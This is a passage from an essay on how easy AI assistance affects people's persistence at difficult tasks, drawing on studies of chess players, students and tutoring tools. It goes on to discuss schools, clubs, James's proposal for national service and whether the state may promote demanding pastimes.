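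Zohar and colleagues make an exception for people who learned to persevere before AI arrived. They think an experienced writer can use AI to save time, while a student still needs to struggle through the whole process. That seems right as long as the student will need the skill. If automation makes human work unnecessary, she might not, and her teachers would have to persuade her that writing well is worth the trouble for its own sake.

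### Harder projects

More hopefully, people may use AI to attempt things they would never have tried alone. Somebody with an idea for a computer game but no training can now build it, and a mathematician can take on a problem that would once have taken a whole career.

The experiments on persistence can't show whether people use the time AI saves to try something harder, because the researchers chose the tasks. In Liu's first experiment, for example, everyone got the same fraction problems. The researchers also took the AI away, which rarely happens to people working on their own projects.

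Some evidence suggests that AI can encourage people. In a survey reported in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65 per cent of humanities and social science students said AI had made them more motivated to learn, and 13 per cent said it had made them less motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites an eight-week programme in which Chinese university students using Duolingo and similar tools became more motivated to learn a language, partly because they felt less anxious. Help from AI also doesn't always leave people knowing less. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less educated people who had used AI on a task scored slightly higher than those who hadn't when they answered questions about it without AI. However, the questions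 came straight after the task and didn't include a new one.

Being more motivated isn't the same as attempting something harder, though. One of Tran's students comes closer to an example of the latter. He wrote computer games for fun, cared about the programming course only for the grade, and was the only student who didn't feel torn about effort. He said AI had made his own projects more enjoyable. He is a single case, but he made his games voluntarily, and the large experiments didn't cover voluntary effort.

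Whether such projects count as difficult depends on what the person still does. If AI writes all the code and he only describes the game, he has finished something complicated without doing much that was hard. If AI handles the routine parts and he spends as long as before on a more ambitious design, he may achieve more than he could have alone. We don't know which is more common. Most of Chen's artists stopped early instead of using the time they saved to improve their pictures, even though there was a prize of 10,000 yuan. But they had been given a small, fixed assignment, and a person with a project of her own can always make it bigger.

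### From fifteen minutes to a lifetime

The experiment by Liu and colleagues took each participant about 15 minutes. Because participants were randomly assigned access to AI, a study like this can show that easy help changes what people do next, and that the change can begin within minutes. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the change lasts for hours or days, or whether daily use would strengthen it.

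This effect could easily fade. Losing a useful tool without warning is annoying, and some people may have skipped a fraction problem for that reason. Half an hour of unaided work might be enough to reset their idea of how long a problem should take. Other effects of AI shrink with time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points of that shift remained five to ten months later.

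But those people had a single conversation, while someone who uses AI every day has her expectations renewed every day. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes people slowly getting used to quick solutions and becoming less willing to do demanding thinking. It overstates the case by citing Liu's experiments as direct evidence, since fifteen minutes is too short to observe a slow change. The danger is probably greatest for children, who may never form the habit of persisting if they always have an assistant. Liu's adults had learned fractions at school and had years of working without AI to fall back on.

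A longer experiment gives the worry a little support. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for one day and some for two weeks. Two weeks after the longer break ended, those who had taken it felt somewhat more competent and more in charge of their lives than the others, though there had been no clear difference on the last day of the break. They may have rediscovered what they could do alone, as Liu's second mechanism would predict, or they may just have been proud of going two weeks without AI. Giving up AI made no detectable difference to how long they worked each day, and the researchers didn't test whether they persisted longer at anything hard.

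A study that followed people's persistence for years would also have problems, because the comparison group would soon be using AI as well. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) tracked the effect of AI conversations on people's beliefs for two months and found that the gap between two groups narrowed mainly because the comparison group had changed.

Under abundance, people would always have AI, instead of losing it after the twelfth problem. Those who wanted to do something hard themselves would have to decide not to ask it for help. Seven of Tran's thirteen students already did this at least some of the time, though they also had the incentive of tests to pass.

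## What could keep difficult pursuits going, and may a society promote them?

Chess players have had decades to get used to machines that can tell them the right move, so they are a good group for testing whether learners can limit how much help they use. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess club members a twelve-week course of practice games. Everyone got automatic tips at critical moments. A randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help whenever they liked, including being shown the best move.

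Players who had a button for AI help improved by 30 per cent, while players without it improved by 64 per cent, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Those with the button used it about five times a game in the first week and eleven times by the last. They also played 24 per cent fewer practice games. They knew the button was bad for them, and one said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on", as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports. The gap in improvement between the two groups was still there weeks after the course ended.

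This is better evidence for the motivational claim than the experiments with fractions, because these people had chosen a difficult pursuit and stuck with it for at least a year. Players who had spent more time on chess before the course lost much less from having the button, but stronger players lost no less than beginners. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that the groups with and without the button both improved more than people who didn't take the course, so the button reduced the course's benefit but didn't eliminate it.

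### Help that leaves the work to the learner

Glessmer also reports that when the researchers asked players with the button what training they would like in future, the most popular answer, from 40 per cent of them, was "no tips". A player who can't resist the button in a lost position may be able to switch it off before the game starts. AI tools could therefore let people choose their level of help in advance and then hold them to it. The chess experiment didn't test this, nor did it test Hamsa Bastani's suggestions of a thirty-second wait or a limit on requests, though charging for help did discourage requests in the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues.

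Many learners seem to want such limits. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students. Two thirds said that when stuck, they wanted hints so they could keep thinking, and more than half said an AI tutor should never give them the answer.

Hints seem safer than answers, as they were for the school students whom Bastani and colleagues studied. A review of older tutoring software, *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), found that hints helped when pupils asked for them and had no significant effect when they appeared automatically. This looks like the opposite of the chess result, most likely because a hint leaves the pupil something to work out, whereas a player who has seen the best move has nothing left to do. But according to the review, pupils with less self-control may click through the hints until they reach the answer.

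The largest test is more encouraging. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students whose teachers designed AI tools for their own courses. Classes chosen at random got the tools a term before the others. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th to 63rd percentile. Most of the teachers made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. But the teachers built 33 kinds of tool, from role-play to exam practice, and the trial was too small to show which kinds worked. It found no change in student engagement, measured by things like attendance and homework.

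Another approach is to teach people to ask better questions. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HelpCoach*, built an add-on that stops vague requests to a chatbot and asks the student what she needs to know and what kind of help she wants, such as a hint or a worked example. Students who used it while learning web programming remembered considerably more a week later than students who had received only a lesson in asking for help. The study had just 40 students, so the true benefit may well be smaller.

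Liu and colleagues want developers to build AI that supports people's long-term abilities. A school can require this of the software it uses, but an adult at home can switch to another chatbot that will tell her the answer. A tool that withholds answers will therefore help her only if she wants it to withhold them.

### What schools could teach

Russell and Scitovsky both wanted schools to prepare people for leisure. This is sensible because the first years of a demanding pastime are often the dullest, and children have adults to push them through. Someone who can already read music at eighteen has much less tedium ahead than someone who starts at forty.

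Schools could also reward effort itself, although the experiments on this don't show that the habit of trying hard lasts. Teachers would also have trouble measuring effort. Researchers have measured it from heartbeats, but a teacher usually sees only the finished essay, which a machine may have written. Pupils will learn to look busy if that earns them marks. Teachers would do better to reward effort they can watch, such as a second attempt at a problem in class.

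Pupils' beliefs about effort may matter as well. In an experiment with 442 people, summarised by Lewis, Christopher Mlynski and colleagues led some participants to believe that hard tasks drain a limited supply of willpower and others to believe that such tasks can be energising. The second group chose harder maths problems. This lesson is easy to teach, but choosing a harder maths problem takes far less commitment than taking up a pursuit such as the cello.

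A city could test the larger idea directly. If more children applied for free violin lessons than it had places for, it could assign the places by lottery, then ask both those who got lessons and those who didn't how they spend their free time twenty years later.

### Norms and clubs

People's effort also depends partly on what they believe others do. In *Effort Norms Encourage More Exertion but Not Less*, Zohar and Inzlicht (2026) report twelve studies in which 1,957 people chose repeatedly between an easy task and a hard one. Those who heard that earlier participants had mostly chosen the hard task chose it more often than a control group that heard nothing. Those who heard that others had mostly chosen the easy task worked, if anything, harder than the control group, even when the researchers tried to make low effort seem more acceptable.

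If people behave like this outside the laboratory, an enthusiastic minority could encourage others to try harder without the idle majority making anyone try less. An older experiment, *Effect of social influence on effort-allocation for monetary rewards* (2015), found that people were most influenced by their peers when effort was unlikely to earn them anything, which would often be the case under abundance.

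But hearing about other people's effort on an unrelated task made no difference, so seeing people work hard at one pursuit may not help others persist at a different one. In one of the twelve studies, people who heard about hard-working predecessors also found the tasks less enjoyable and less meaningful than the control group did. These participants were reacting to strangers over a short session. Norms can apparently weaken over years, since unemployed people mind unemployment less when their neighbours are also out of work. If hardly anyone played an instrument, there would also be few people to teach one.

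Clubs can make a norm local and specific. A rowing club sets the hour of practice, gives its members races to train for, and puts eight people in a boat that can't leave without all of them. This doesn't require anyone outside the club to need the result. Competitions can also ban machines, which gives players a reason to practise without them. But the chess players kept pressing the button even though they already belonged to clubs and their coaches reminded them to practise. Clubs may be better at getting people to practise than at stopping them from taking shortcuts when they do.

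Apprenticeship deals with shortcuts better, because a master can see whether a beginner needs a hint or another hour alone. In the past, masters usually got useful labour in return for teaching. If machines did that labour, masters would teach only if they enjoyed it or were paid, and apprenticeship might need public money to survive.

### James's army

In *The Moral Equivalent of War* (James, 1910), William James argued that people had learned courage, discipline and devotion to something larger than themselves through war, for all its horror. He thought peace would last only if people learned these virtues in some other way: "A permanently successful peace-economy cannot be a simple pleasure-economy."

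James's solution was to conscript young men for hard civilian work. Waging Nonviolence's *William James' wars against war* (2010) quotes his list of postings, which includes coal mines, fishing fleets in December, dish-washing and the frames of skyscrapers. Conscripts could choose among the jobs but not refuse them all. James hoped the work would knock the childishness out of "our gilded youth". He also thought the draft would be fairer than a world where accidents of birth gave some people nothing but toil and others none. Scene4 quotes him as expecting "painful work done cheerily because the duty is temporary". The Spectator's *The Military Spirit and Pragmatism*, published the same year as James's proposal, called the plan enticing but probably unattainable.

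James relied on pride in being needed. He wrote that a man's qualities gain dignity when he knows that the community he serves needs him. His plan could therefore succeed if people had an income without work but were still needed to wash dishes. It would fail if human work were redundant, because a conscript who knew that a machine could wash the dishes would have no reason for pride. His work would resemble one of Suits's games, except that he would not have accepted the rules willingly.

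Some evidence suggests that compulsory service benefits people. *Great British National Service* (2023), a report by the think tank Onward, cites a study of Denmark's draft lottery, which found that service improved men's literacy and numeracy ten years later, most of all among those with the weakest skills. Because the men were chosen by lottery, serving probably caused the improvement. But armies need soldiers who can read and count, and may simply have taught them these skills. The result doesn't show whether former conscripts went on to pursue difficult goals voluntarily.

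Evidence on milder schemes is less clear. Henderson, Brown and Pancer, in *Curriculum Requirements and Subsequent Civic Engagement*, describe the evidence on compulsory community service in schools as mixed. Brookings (2019) says that American service programmes such as AmeriCorps, which people join voluntarily, "probably" repay their cost reliably, but calls for better studies. As with retired volunteers, the people who join may have been more energetic to begin with.

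Compulsory service would reach people who would never volunteer. But the aim is voluntary effort, and someone forced to haul fishing nets for two years may never want to do such work again. If self-determination theory is right, people are more likely to keep caring about hard work they chose. Voluntary service in places that really need help therefore seems better, even though it would miss many of the people James most wanted to reach.

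### May the state take sides?

The Cato Institute, in *Mandatory Universal National Service*, objects to compulsory service as incompatible with a free society. Liberal neutrality provides grounds for objecting even to gentler policies, such as free cello lessons. It holds that the state should leave people free to pursue their own ideas of a good life and shouldn't reward or penalise any of them. On this view, the state shouldn't favour playing the cello over watching television.

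The economist Daniel Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, thinks automation will make neutrality very hard to maintain. He distinguishes strong neutrality, which requires the state to help or hinder all ways of life equally, from weak neutrality, which only forbids the state to act in order to favour one way of life. Every real government breaks the strong version. Pensions, for example, encourage people to take their leisure late in life, though they satisfy the weak version if their purpose is to give old people an income.

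Susskind argues that governments will soon break the weak rule too. If machines leave too few jobs, a government might pay everyone a basic income or guarantee everyone a job. Either would give people an income, but to choose between them, he says, the government must decide whether people can find meaning without work. Its choice will favour either work or other sources of meaning, such as family and community. As leisure grows, people will also notice how the state already shapes it. The British government, for example, encourages children to swim and cycle, and makes many museums free.

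He is right that these questions will become harder to avoid, but his argument does not refute weak neutrality. A government could pay a basic income because citizens disagree about how to live and money is useful for almost any plan. That may help family life more than working life, but weak neutrality permits such side effects. The government could also guarantee jobs because many citizens want them, without judging whether they are right to want them.

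Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the state need not be neutral about which ways of life are good. His position is also called perfectionism, but it is a claim about politics. Someone could believe that people live well by developing their capacities and still want the government to stay out of it. Raz thought a person leads a life of her own only if she has a range of worthwhile options, and that many of those options depend on shared institutions. For example, nobody can be an orchestral cellist in a country without orchestras. He concluded that the state may support worthwhile activities, as long as it doesn't force anyone to take part.

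Defenders of neutrality answer that people must pay the taxes that fund concerts, even if no one has to attend. They also distrust officials' taste, with some reason, since educated people have often mistaken their own amusements for the higher ones. Zohar and colleagues cite research in which people said they preferred ease but rated lives of effortful engagement as more desirable and morally superior. But even if most people admire effort, that doesn't answer the case for neutrality, because a majority's ideal of the good life is still only one among several.

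### One town's budget

Suppose a town has 50,000 adults, and machines produce enough for each to receive 20,000 pounds a year, or 1 billion pounds in total. The council could spend 1 per cent of this, or 10 million pounds, on amateur orchestras, sports clubs and an observatory where residents can do their own science. Each adult would then receive 200 pounds less a year.

If 5,000 people joined in, the scheme would cost 2,000 pounds for each of them. If 3,000 of them would have played or run or watched the stars anyway, the scheme would have drawn in only 2,000 new people, at a cost of 5,000 pounds each. The other 45,000 residents would have paid for something they never used.

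A cellist who receives 200 pounds from the council still needs a hall, a conductor and sixty other players before she can play in an orchestra. They may all want an orchestra and never manage to organise one. Handing out cash seems neutral, but it may not solve this problem. The council could solve it without judging anybody's taste by letting each resident either keep the money or assign it to any club, including a film club. Perfectionists of Raz's kind would object that film clubs might attract most of the money. They would support the orchestra directly if they thought playing in it was a more valuable option and likely to disappear.

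The aim also affects what the council should pay for. If it wants to encourage difficult pursuits, it should fund lessons and rehearsal rooms rather than subsidized tickets to professional concerts, because attending a concert usually takes little effort. If machines would find every comet first, the council couldn't justify the observatory by its discoveries and would have to argue that some residents want to find a comet themselves.

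A hedonist would ask whether the 2,000 new participants gained more enjoyment than the whole town would have gained from the cash. A perfectionist about well-being could count their growing skill as a benefit even if they enjoyed themselves no more than before.

For people with a secure 20,000 pounds a year, giving up 1 per cent to keep such options open seems reasonable. It would be a bad bargain in a town where people needed that 200 pounds for a month's heating.

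### People who have had enough hardship

Many people will find it offensive for a comfortable government to arrange difficulties for its citizens' own good, and this charge of paternalism is fair against some of these proposals but not others. A player who asks her chess program to hide the answers has chosen that limit herself. Free lessons are optional, though somebody has to pay for them. A law that made every AI tutor withhold answers from adults would override their choices, and James's draft would do so for years. The objection is weaker for children, because schools already make them do difficult things.

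Manufactured hardship can also be cruel. A young woman who spent her teens nursing a disabled mother doesn't need a winter on a fishing boat to toughen her, and someone in constant pain already exerts herself to get through the day. Even Zohar and colleagues think it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. In Hirji's terms, pain and exhaustion are obstacles to an activity, not part of it, so a society that cared about difficult pursuits would try to remove these obstacles.

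A compulsory scheme could exempt people who had suffered enough, but they would then have to convince officials that their lives had been hard enough. Voluntary offers, such as free cello lessons, avoid this problem because anyone who is too tired can decline.
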